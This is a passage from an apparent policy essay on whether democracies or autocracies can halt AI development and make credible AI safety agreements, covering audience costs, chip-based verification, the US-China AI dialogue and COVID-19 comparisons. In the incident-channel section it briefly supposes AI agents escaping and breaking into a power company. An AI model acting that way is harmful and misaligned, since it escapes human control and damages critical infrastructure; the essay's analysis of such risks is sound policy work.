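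Local governments would have to help enforce any halt ordered by Beijing, and they have their own money in AI. American Affairs reports that provinces usually have to add their own funds to get national investment, and that officials win promotion through visible results in favored industries. Many cities issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, also pays companies 1 million yuan for making a model open source, the step that makes a later halt least effective.

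Xi has criticized this enthusiasm, asking in July 2025 whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was worried about wasteful duplication rather than safety, but a leader who wants fewer AI projects could close the weaker ones at little political risk, though those are unlikely to be the ones building the most dangerous models.

An American president would face less obstruction from local officials. But investors and the armed forces would object to a long halt, and the companies could go to court, as the German power companies did.

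### Choosing the right thing to stop

China's bans are good evidence that its government can stop an industry it considers harmful or dispensable, but much weaker evidence that it would stop one it considers essential. Outsiders cannot observe the bans Chinese leaders considered and rejected as too expensive, so the known cases make the state look more willing to halt industries than it is.

These cases also show that a government can enforce an order without achieving its purpose. The mining ban may have increased emissions, and the tutoring ban made private lessons more expensive for many families. Both bans restricted supply while demand remained. A government would repeat the mistake with AI if it closed the best-known developers while companies and ministries still wanted the most capable models and would pay less visible developers to build them.

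Democracies make mistakes of this kind too. Germany replaced much of its lost nuclear power with coal power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. As with hunger in India, slow and familiar deaths drew less attention from voters than a sudden disaster. After a frightening AI accident, the same bias would favor action but would not help voters choose which models to halt.

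The moratorium on recombinant DNA was better judged, although the danger turned out to be smaller than the scientists who called for it had feared. They asked for a pause on two kinds of experiments, let other research continue, and met seven months later to decide what should replace the pause. Governments could design an AI halt in the same way, by naming the abilities that justify it, such as self-replication, and setting a date for outside experts to review it. Chinese scientists have already proposed red lines of this kind, so such a halt would not require a democracy. Under either system, rulers would have to let the experts report that the halt was too broad or too narrow, and be willing to change it.

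## Whether other countries can trust a state's AI safety promises

An international agreement to limit AI helps only if each side expects the other to keep it. Political scientists have long suspected that democracies make more credible promises, because voters can punish leaders who break them. The evidence for this is weaker than it once seemed, and the United States has withdrawn from several prominent agreements since 2018.

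### When keeping a promise pays

AI limits are hard to believe because cheating could be both profitable and hard to see. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a forbidden training run looks much like ordinary work in a data center. In simplified form, a state keeps a promise if

p(c + a) > b

Here b is what the state gains by cheating, p is the chance that others find out, and c is the penalty foreign governments then impose, such as sanctions. The audience cost, a, is the penalty a leader faces at home for failing to carry out a public promise or threat.

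| Gain from cheating (b) | Foreign penalty (c) | Audience cost (a) | Chance of discovery needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 | Above 0.625 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | Above 0.83 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | Above 0.5 |

If a state gains 10 by breaking its promise and faces a foreign penalty of 8 and no audience cost, even certain discovery doesn't deter it. But a large enough foreign penalty can make up for the missing audience cost, so a leader who answers to nobody at home can still be a reliable partner. Governments willing to impose a penalty of 20 on China or the United States would be hard to find, since they would suffer from it too.

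The gain from cheating also depends on what rulers believe about AI. If they think a six-month lead would let them dominate their rivals, the gain may be larger than any penalty. Rulers who think the forbidden model might kill them expect to lose by cheating, so they will keep the promise even without inspectors.

### Audience costs and regime type

James Fearon introduced audience costs in "Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes" (1994). In his model of a public confrontation between two states, either can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. Backing down hurts a leader more at home the further the confrontation has gone. A leader with a lot to lose is less likely to back down, and the other side knows it. Fearon expected audience costs to be higher in democracies, but his article was theoretical and did not measure them.

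Jessica Weeks replied in "Autocratic Audience Costs" (2008) that a leader doesn't need voters to be accountable. Senior party members or officers can also punish him, provided they can act together, they dislike seeing him back down, and foreigners can tell. She examined how often the target of a military threat or move responded with one of its own. If democracies' threats were more believable, their targets should have resisted less often, but democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies. The main exception was personalist regimes, whose insiders can't safely organize against the leader.

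Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser pointed out in "The Illusion of Democratic Credibility" (2012) that the standard lists of disputes contain few real threats, and that a target that doesn't respond with force has not necessarily given in. They instead used a new list of more than 200 threats in which one state demanded that another do something, and checked whether the target complied. Threats from democracies succeeded no more often than threats from other states.

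That removes the main statistical reason for thinking that a democracy's word is more credible in a crisis, but it doesn't prove that audience costs are zero. Democracies may make harder demands, or their targets may give in before anyone issues a formal threat.

China today also fits Weeks's conditions poorly, because after Xi's purges it is hard to see who would punish him for breaking a promise.

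### From threats to treaties

Whether leaders carry out their threats is in some ways a poor guide to whether states will keep a treaty. Everyone can see whether a leader carried out a threat, usually within weeks and while the same leader is in office. A limit on AI would have to last for years, under leaders who never agreed to it, and a breach might stay hidden, leaving citizens unable to punish it.

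Voters may not care much that their government has broken an international promise, even when they hear about it. In a survey experiment for "Promises or Policies?" (2014), Stephen Chaudoin told some Americans that a trade restriction would violate an international agreement. People without firm views on trade disapproved of the violation, but those who already had an opinion about the policy hardly reacted. A voter convinced that the United States must beat China in AI would probably not punish a president for breaking an agreed limit on AI, and might reward him.

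Military alliances are a closer parallel, since they are written promises that may last for decades. In "Alliance Reliability in Times of War" (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds examined what allies did when wars broke out between 1816 and 1944 and found that democracies were less likely to violate their obligations. She, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel later found that a new leader with a different base of supporters made autocracies, but not democracies, more likely to break an alliance. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached nearly the opposite conclusion in "Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies" (2004), arguing that shifting majorities make democratic policy unstable.

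This research supports at most a modest democratic advantage. It also concerns promises that are easy to check, since other countries can see whether an ally has joined a war.

### Cheating in secret

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, and began violating it almost immediately. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that looked like a civilian drug business. At its height, the whole weapons program employed tens of thousands of people.

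All the terms on the left of the condition were close to zero. The convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet citizens didn't know about the program and couldn't have voted against it. American officials suspected a violation after the leak at Sverdlovsk but had no proof until October 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

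According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, some Soviet officials assumed that the United States was cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, but he couldn't prove it without inspections.

Democracies can also hide violations, though they find it harder to keep large ones secret for long. After Nixon ordered the destruction of toxin weapons, the CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. A Senate committee exposed this in a televised hearing in 1975. The amount was trivial compared with the Soviet Biopreparat program, and the Soviet Union had no equivalent of that committee.

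### Leaving in public

The United States has more often broken its commitments openly. In 2015 it and six other governments agreed to limit Iran's nuclear program in return for lifting sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but Donald Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran started exceeding the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the level needed for a bomb.

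The Paris climate agreement has had an even less steady American partner.

| Date | US status in the Paris Agreement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Joins under Obama |
| November 2020 | Leaves under Trump |
| February 2021 | Rejoins under Biden |
| January 2026 | Leaves again under Trump |

Neither case involved concealment, so p was 1, but a changed. Obama would have suffered politically at home for abandoning his own agreements, whereas Trump had campaigned against both and was keeping a promise to his voters by leaving. In the example above, a leader with an audience cost of 8 faces a total cost of 16 and stays, while a successor with an audience cost of zero faces a total cost of 8 and leaves.

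Obama had joined both agreements without a Senate vote, so his successor did not need one to leave. Senate approval makes an agreement more likely to last but doesn't guarantee it. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although the Senate had approved it 30 years earlier. Autocracies leave agreements too. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

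For AI limits, secret cheating is usually worse than open withdrawal because the cheater may gain two years on rivals who are still holding back. Open withdrawal warns rivals, who can resume their own work or press the country to return. An agreement can also reduce the damage from withdrawal by requiring notice. The missile treaty required six months, which would be short for AI. A year would be safer if a country needs about that long to rebuild its training program.

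But notice that a country is leaving an agreement doesn't help much if the danger is loss of control. Once one country leaves, the others will probably feel they have to go back to racing.

### What inspectors would learn

States often refuse inspections that could reveal secret cheating. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020). Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. If no level of access can confirm compliance without also helping an enemy, the two sides can't agree, even though both would be better off spending less on weapons.

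Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms races that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. One involves Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had destroyed most of his banned weapons but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because he feared they would help the United States find and kill him. His fear had some basis. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and within weeks American newspapers reported that spies had used the inspection program to eavesdrop on his security forces.

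Democracies also worry about what inspections might reveal. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would expose military and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheaters.

AI makes the trade-off between verification and security harder. An inspector checking whether a company is training a forbidden model might need to see its code, training records and data center layout. A spy could use the same information to steal the model or sabotage the site. AI's military and civilian versions also look alike, and it is in use throughout the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in "Dual Use Deception" (2023) that agreements are least likely for technologies with both of these features.

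Even ordinary talks about AI safety can reveal things a state would rather keep private. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Vincent Chow (2026) reports that former officials said discussing AI safety gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington a good reason to hold the talks, but Chinese officials will see it as a reason to say less.

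### What insiders, courts and journalists add

People inside a country can reveal a violation without foreign inspectors ever entering a data center. Suppose inspection alone has a 40 percent chance of uncovering a secret training run, and employees or reporters independently have another 40 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64

which is just above the 0.625 needed in the first row of the table. Neither would be enough alone.

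A state where insiders can't speak out needs better inspection to earn the same trust. If its leader also faces no audience cost, the foreign penalty has to be above 15.6 rather than 8, even with a 64 percent chance of detection. Insiders in autocracies sometimes talk, as Pasechnik did, but they usually have to leave the country first.

An open society also reveals more about itself than any agreement requires. Chinese officials could read about the Hugging Face attack in American newspapers. To learn of a similar failure in a Chinese laboratory, American officials would have to rely much more on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. The United States therefore gives away more information, but it can also offer other countries more proof that it is keeping its promises. It would lose most of that ability if it classified frontier AI.

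Courts give other countries only limited assurance that a state will keep its promises. They can hold a government to rules that are part of domestic law. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below the 1990 level by the end of 2020. But when members of Congress sued President Carter for ending a defense treaty with Taiwan, the US Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power to end it. A judge might therefore make an American company obey a law limiting AI training, but probably wouldn't stop a president from withdrawing from the treaty that the law implements.

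### Technical checks

Where insiders can't speak out, technical checks might partly replace their reports. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips in a data center would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the company would keep a log of its training data and settings. An inspector could later pick a chip, ask for the log and rerun a small part of the training to check that it produced the recorded fingerprint. If it didn't, the inspector would know that the company was hiding something about the training.

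Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. Suppose a country has declared all its AI chips and secretly uses 5 percent of them for forbidden training. The chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of these is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Random checks have a 64 percent chance of detecting a training run that uses 20 chips and a 95 percent chance of detecting one that uses 60. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so it is hard to hide from these checks.

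The calculation fails if the forbidden chips are at a site the country never declared. Inspectors would have to count chips as they leave the factory and track them afterwards, which gets harder as China makes more of its own. The method is also of little use for models that need few chips, and the number needed for a given ability keeps falling.

Someone could also tamper with the equipment. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an, China, stuffed cotton into air quality monitors to improve the readings. Chips would need seals and software that reveal tampering, and each side would need to be sure the other had not hidden a listening device in them.

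In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent verification methods. Three rely on hardware built into AI chips or attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Much of the hardware doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it. Until it has been built and tested, a state without protected insiders would be missing roughly half of the proposed system and couldn't rely on the rest.

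An agreement could partly replace domestic whistleblowers by letting inspectors interview engineers abroad, accompanied by their families, and offer them asylum. The UN tried to interview Iraqi weapons scientists privately in 2002 and 2003, but most insisted on a witness or a tape recorder. China would be at least as reluctant to let its best AI researchers travel for such interviews as Iraq was with its weapons scientists.

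### The "Super Intelligence" dialogue

The United States and China have begun with talks, which are much easier than inspection. They held one official meeting on AI risks under Joe Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold talks again.

On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the proposal covers incidents that threaten national security. The two sides did not discuss chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

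At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says the next round would be in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text kept the usual term.

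It is unclear whether the November round took place. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the governments had not announced a separate date as of November 17. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen two days later and discussed AI. On November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the dialogue as due that month in an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026). No public announcement of a separate session had appeared by early December.

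The governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. In September, Sing Tao Daily (2026) reported Bessent as saying that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI risks. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before leaving for China, he said the summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He didn't report afterwards that they had done so.

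AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account of an agreement that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. In 2024 Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement about nuclear weapons. Both promises are hard to check, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step. They may hold anyway, since few commanders want to give up control of a major attack.

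### What the incident channel can do

The incident channel requires less of either side than a limit would, but according to EconoTimes, public statements leave out who would staff it, which incidents count and what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Suppose that Chinese AI agents escaped and broke into an American power company. A prompt message from Beijing might prevent retaliation, but only if someone in Washington received and believed it.

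China has sometimes declined to use such lines when relations were bad. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Even Australia, a close American ally, did not learn of OpenAI's Medicare breach until months later. China's pressure to report quickly may help its government learn of incidents, but no agreement lets the United States check whether China has failed to send an alert.

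In *What Will the US and China Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, called for firmer terms than public American statements contain: a shared definition of major risks, deadlines for reporting, and consequences for failing to report. A real penalty would give states more reason to report, so the proposal is useful if the Chinese government adopts it. But the commentary isn't an official position, and it includes no way for the United States to discover a Chinese failure to report.

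It also quoted a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who suggested that his state could cooperate with China first. California can't sign a treaty, but its policy might survive a change of president. Trump, who must leave office by January 2029, described the relationship in more personal terms in Shenzhen, telling Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

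### Would China pause?

On September 8, Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." A few days later, the Chinese ministries rejected Amodei's slowdown, which seems to confirm Bessent's prediction. But nobody has offered China an equal limit with inspections, so we don't know whether it would accept one.

An invented example shows why the details matter. Suppose each country values a world in which both limit AI at 10 and a race at 4. A country that limits itself while the other races gets 0, and one that races while the other holds back gets 8. If q is the chance that the other side keeps the limit, holding back is better when

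10q > 8q + 4(1 − q)

which means q must be above two-thirds. Both countries would prefer the mutual limit, but if each thinks the other has only a 50 percent chance of keeping it, both will race. Bessent's remark would then be accurate partly because Chinese officials expect the same of the Americans.

If a country could gain 12 by racing alone, it would cheat even if it fully trusted the other side to hold back, and only a penalty would make the agreement work. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute in Washington, says Bessent's remark could mean either that Chinese cooperation would change American policy or that nothing would.

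The institute argues that the two governments need mutual self-interest rather than trust. It expects the Chinese Communist Party to fear a rogue model that causes chaos across China, particularly one that an American company released in a hurry. It recommends that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and answer their questions. That would be an easy way to raise q, because it would show that the American government takes such failures seriously.

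Self-interest is enough to start talks and might sustain an incident channel. A limit on training would need more than self-interest, because both sides could want the limit and still cheat. The most obvious foreign penalty is to cut off China's supply of advanced chips, but this would deter cheating only if China could avoid it by complying. The United States tightened its chip controls again three days before the Shenzhen summit, without linking them to any safety promise. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it wanted to build its own. If it succeeds, the threat to withhold American chips will weaken each year.

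### An independent regulator in a one-party state

Several treaty proposals depend on national regulators. *A Narrow Path* (2024), published by the campaign group ControlAI, would give each country a regulator that is adequately independent of political decisions and has the power to stop training runs and revoke licenses.

Some who have studied the plan argue that a one-party state can't host such a body, because the regulator's superiors belong to the party that also promotes the industry. The regulator might begin by overlooking one training run that a favored company understated, then accept a weakened test, until its certificates no longer mean much. Foreign governments would expect this and discount the certificates from the start.

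This objection is right about independence, but outsiders may be able to trust a regulator that isn't independent if they can check its work. China's nuclear safety regulator answers to the government, but international inspectors visit some of the country's civilian nuclear sites. As a recognized nuclear weapons state, China chose which sites to offer, so this arrangement is weaker than what an AI treaty would need. It does show that China will accept foreign inspectors when the subject isn't too sensitive.

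Inspectors sent by the central government could help stop local officials from protecting companies, but they wouldn't help if national leaders decided to cheat. An elected government doesn't guarantee independent regulators either. In June 2025, President Trump fired a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause, though the commissioner could say publicly that none was given.

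### Binding rules at home

A government that wants others to believe its offer can start by restricting its own companies. Before the September talks, Chinese state television said the United States must first prove that its rules were "equally effective against its own companies."

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly done so. The US government forced Anthropic's models offline and delayed OpenAI's, but did not restrict Chinese models with published weights. An Illinois law will also require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But the federal framework for testing models is secret, so Chinese officials can't tell how strictly the government applies it. The June order against Anthropic applied only to foreigners' access, so Chinese officials could reasonably see it as another export control.

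The same demand applies to China. Its framework on loss of control of AI is advisory, and its offers to cooperate would be more believable if developers had to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release. A government that delays a popular Chinese model after a failed test gives up money, which makes the rule more convincing than a speech, and foreigners could see the delay without entering a laboratory.

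A Chinese law limiting AI couldn't bind China's top leaders, who could ignore it or tell the regulator to make an exception. It would mainly be useful as evidence of what they want, though it would also create officials whose job is to enforce the limit. An American law would constrain the president more, because repealing it would require Congress, so an American offer backed by a statute would be more credible than one backed by Trump's word or an executive order.

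### Seoul and Manchester

The commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 are a useful test, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety policy. When a broken promise is certain to be discovered, the penalty and embarrassment together only have to outweigh the gain from breaking it. The Seoul commitments carried no penalty, so companies risked only embarrassment, and just 12 of the 20 published a policy, although doing so is easy. Verification would not have kept Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause either, since it did so openly.

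On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact," in which governments would make promises of their own. Britain will pursue it when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026).

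The G20 works by consensus, and its members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as well as the large democracies. Its text will therefore have to satisfy both Xi and Trump. In Shenzhen, Xi called for safety coordination and Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position is more encouraging, but leaders can easily make such statements without acting on them. At a Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a general declaration on AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign, but nobody could tell from this which of the three would restrict a dangerous model.

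Independent checks would do more for credibility than any other part of the Compact, but governments with secrets will resist them. Britain could offer its AI Security Institute, which has already tested Chinese and American models, to do the checking. But neither the American nor the Chinese government has promised the institute access to unreleased models.

Britain also has a credibility problem. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Without that law, Britain would be asking other countries to accept independent checks that it doesn't yet require of developers at home.

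## COVID-19 as a test of democracies and autocracies

By the end of March 2020, nearly every government was dealing with the new virus. COVID-19 therefore allows a comparison of well over a hundred countries facing the same danger. Their governments had to hear the warning, contain the virus and later work out how to lift their restrictions.

### The warning from Wuhan

On December 26, 2019, Zhang Jixian, a Wuhan doctor who had worked on the 2003 SARS outbreak, saw something unusual in the lung scans of an elderly couple. *Who Was the First Doctor to Report the COVID-19 Outbreak in Wuhan* (Li, Cui and Zhang, 2020) credits her with the first report of the disease, and officials later honored her for it.

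Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at another hospital, made no formal report but told colleagues in an online chat group on December 30 that seven patients had tested positive for SARS. On January 3 police made him sign a statement that he had "seriously disrupted social order," according to *Truth Distancing?*, an article on whistleblowing. *What do we believe in?* recounts that police also reprimanded seven other doctors who had shared similar information. Li caught the virus and died in February.

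Scientists were making progress much faster than officials would let them report it. Most of these dates come from the Associated Press's *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), which drew on internal documents and recordings of meetings at the World Health Organization (WHO).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 27, 2019 | A private company has most of the virus's genome and alerts Wuhan officials |
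| January 2, 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology has the full genome |
| January 5 | Two more government laboratories and Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai have it |
| January 11 | Zhang Yongzhen publishes it ahead of the authorities |
| January 12 | Government laboratories publish theirs |
| January 20 | Officials confirm that people can infect one another |
| January 23 | Wuhan locks down |
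| January 30 | The WHO declares a global emergency |

The National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. It later said it wanted to prevent an accidental release and have four laboratories confirm the result. These aims were sensible, but the ban left scientists in Thailand, who had found a new coronavirus in a traveler from Wuhan, without a Chinese genome to compare it with. The day after Zhang Yongzhen published the genome, the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification."

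The outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between January 2 and January 30, doubling about every four days. At that rate, it grew more than twentyfold in the 18 days between the first full genome and the public confirmation.

The dictator's dilemma explains only part of this. Local officials did discourage bad news, but Zhang Yongzhen told the national commission in early January that the virus was probably infectious. Associated Press' *China Confronts COVID 19* (2021) reports that by mid-January the government was ordering preparations while playing down the danger in public. As at Sverdlovsk, the state knew more than the doctors and citizens who needed the information.

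China corrected some mistakes quickly. *Communication Mechanisms and Implications of the COVID-19 Risk Event* reports that the Supreme People's Court defended the eight doctors on its official microblog on January 28. By February 21 the authorities had penalized 620 officials in Wuhan, according to *The Lessons and Experiences That Can Be Learned From China*. But the government also froze meaningful efforts to trace the virus's origins, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins*. This limited what other countries could learn about preventing the next outbreak.

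### Democracies that heard the warning and waited

By the end of January 2020, any government could have learned about the virus from the news. Most still did too little, according to *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response that WHO members had requested. When the WHO declared an international emergency, there were 98 known cases outside China. Six weeks later there were 118,000 worldwide, including China.

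In the United States, the first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, and regulators did not let most other laboratories use their own tests until February 29. Helen Chu, a researcher in Seattle, had many nasal swabs from a flu study but no permission to test them for the coronavirus. In late February her team tested some anyway and found an infected teenager who had not traveled abroad. Officials soon told the team to stop, because the laboratory lacked the necessary certification and the participants had not agreed to that use of their samples. Like Zhang Yongzhen, Chu had to break a rule to give an important warning, though she did not risk prison.

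President Trump told the reporter Bob Woodward on February 7 that the virus was deadlier than flu, but told the public for weeks that it was under control. Woodward taped the conversation but did not publish it until September. *Attacks on Health Care Workers in Historical Pandemics and COVID-19* lists the United States alongside China, Malaysia, Russia and Egypt as places where employers fired, or the state imprisoned, health workers who complained about missing protective equipment or criticized officials online.

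Britain locked down on March 23, 2020. Its public inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down a week earlier could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro fired his health minister that April for supporting restrictions. Voters, courts and newspapers in both countries could criticize these decisions but could not make a leader act in the few weeks when action would have saved the most lives.

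### Who contained the virus

Once China's leaders decided to stop the virus, they largely succeeded. They confined people to their homes, tested whole cities repeatedly and traced contacts through their phones. *China's Fight Against COVID-19* cites a modelling estimate that without these measures China would have had 67 times as many cases by the end of February 2020.

Hidden deaths cannot explain China's low COVID-19 death toll in 2020 and 2021. China reported 4,820 deaths for those two years, while *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* (Li, 2025) cites an academic estimate of about 17,900. Even the higher figure is about 1.3 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with a world average of 120. Death records for early 2020 show 56 percent more deaths than expected in three Wuhan districts, but no overall increase elsewhere in China.

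Several democracies did about as well, with much less coercion in two of these cases.

| | Main approach in 2020 | Reported deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Early border checks, quarantine and tracing | 0.3 |
| China | Local lockdowns, mass testing and tracing | About 3 |
| New Zealand | Closed border and a strict national lockdown | 5 |
| South Korea | Mass testing and tracing | 18 |
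| United States | Varied by state | More than 1,000 |
| Britain | Late national lockdowns | More than 1,000 |

Taiwan, a democracy, acted fastest. Early on December 31, a Taiwanese health official read a copy of Li Wenliang's message, which Wuhan police treated as a rumor, on an online forum. The message helped protect Taiwan, which had announced by the next day that it would screen travelers.

South Korea changed its laws after another coronavirus, MERS, killed 38 people there in 2015. It approved a company's COVID-19 test on February 4, 2020, more than three weeks before American regulators let most laboratories use their own tests. New Zealand locked down on March 25, when it had about 200 cases and no deaths.

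Autocracies' responses to COVID-19 varied as much as those of democracies. Vietnam closed schools, quarantined contacts and reported 35 deaths in 2020. Alexander Lukashenko, the personalist ruler of Belarus, dismissed the danger and recommended vodka and saunas. Recent experience of SARS or MERS and acting early seem to have mattered more than whether a government was elected.

### The end of zero-COVID

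China kept trying to stop every outbreak until December 2022, long after most countries had accepted that the virus would spread. The Omicron variant was so contagious that the policy required ever larger lockdowns, including one that kept most of Shanghai's 25 million people at home for about two months.

China's government had good reason to prepare for the end of zero-COVID. In May 2022 Chinese researchers published a model that projected 1.55 million deaths if the country reopened without further precautions, and they recommended a safer, scheduled reopening (reviewed in Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Excess mortality in Mainland China*). That month, party leaders told officials to fight any speech that questioned zero-COVID. Censors also removed remarks by the head of the WHO, who had called the policy unsustainable.

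China had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, but its vaccines worked less well against Omicron. The government did not let citizens have foreign mRNA vaccines, which were more effective. In late November 2022, only about 40 percent of people aged 80 or over had received a booster.

Chinese officials eased the country's zero-COVID rules slightly on November 11, 2022. Later that month, people protested in several cities after a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi, where many blamed lockdown barriers for the deaths. On December 7, at the start of winter, the government abandoned most of its restrictions at once. The protests may have hastened the decision, but the easing had begun earlier and Omicron was already spreading across the country. Roughly nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks.

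Chinese authorities reported about 81,000 hospital deaths between December 9 and January 30. China does not publish monthly totals of all deaths, so researchers had to use indirect methods to estimate excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. Fung and colleagues found four national estimates.

| Main evidence | Whom and when it covers | Excess deaths |
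|---|---|---|
| Online searches about mourning and funerals | Everyone, December to February | 713,000 |
| Obituaries | City residents, December and January | 917,000 |
| A survey about deaths in the family | Everyone, December and January | 1.35 million |
| University obituaries and online searches | People aged 30 or over, December and January | 1.87 million |

All four figures are uncertain. The highest, from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has a margin of error of 0.7 to 4.4 million deaths. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead modeled infections and estimated 1.41 million deaths from the disease itself. The lowest estimate from a model of that kind was 153,000 to 249,000, based on the assumption that the virus was as deadly as in South Korea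 or Hong Kong. Official records that researchers obtained for one town and one district in Shanghai show at least two and a half times the normal number of deaths, so the official national count almost certainly left out most COVID-19 deaths.

China kept some of its earlier gains after it reopened. Estimates of deaths after the reopening range from 50 to 133 per 100,000 people, whereas the United States had already lost about 280 per 100,000 by the end of 2021, according to WHO figures. *Inferring China’s excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which has the lowest estimate, calculates that zero-COVID saved about 1.48 million lives while it lasted, or 767,000 after subtracting deaths from the reopening.

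New Zealand is a better benchmark for China, because it also kept the virus out at first. Its government gave up on elimination in October 2021 but kept the border largely closed until 90 percent of people aged 12 or over had received two vaccine doses. It let the virus spread in 2022, and total deaths over the whole period stayed close to normal. China had a year longer to prepare but lost far more people.

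### Why early studies favored autocracies

A comparison of only a few countries can make either regime type look good, depending on which are chosen. Researchers who compared many countries in the pandemic's first year mostly found that democracies did worse. *Political regimes and deaths in the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Cepaluni, Dorsch and Branyiczki, 2022) examined 106 countries during the first 100 days and found that democracies had 71 percent more deaths per person, after adjusting for exposure to the virus.

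Democracies also imposed milder restrictions than autocracies, and similar restrictions saved fewer lives in democracies. Cepaluni and colleagues suggest that democratic governments introduced restrictions too late and that more of their citizens disobeyed. The results were much the same when the researchers checked for underreporting using measures of government transparency and the quality of death registration.

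The gap in reported deaths kept growing, and a year into the pandemic the average reported death rate was 3.7 times as high in democracies as in autocracies, according to Cassan and Van Steenvoort's *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate* (2021). They consider three explanations: autocracies controlled the virus better, hid deaths, or differed from democracies in other ways.

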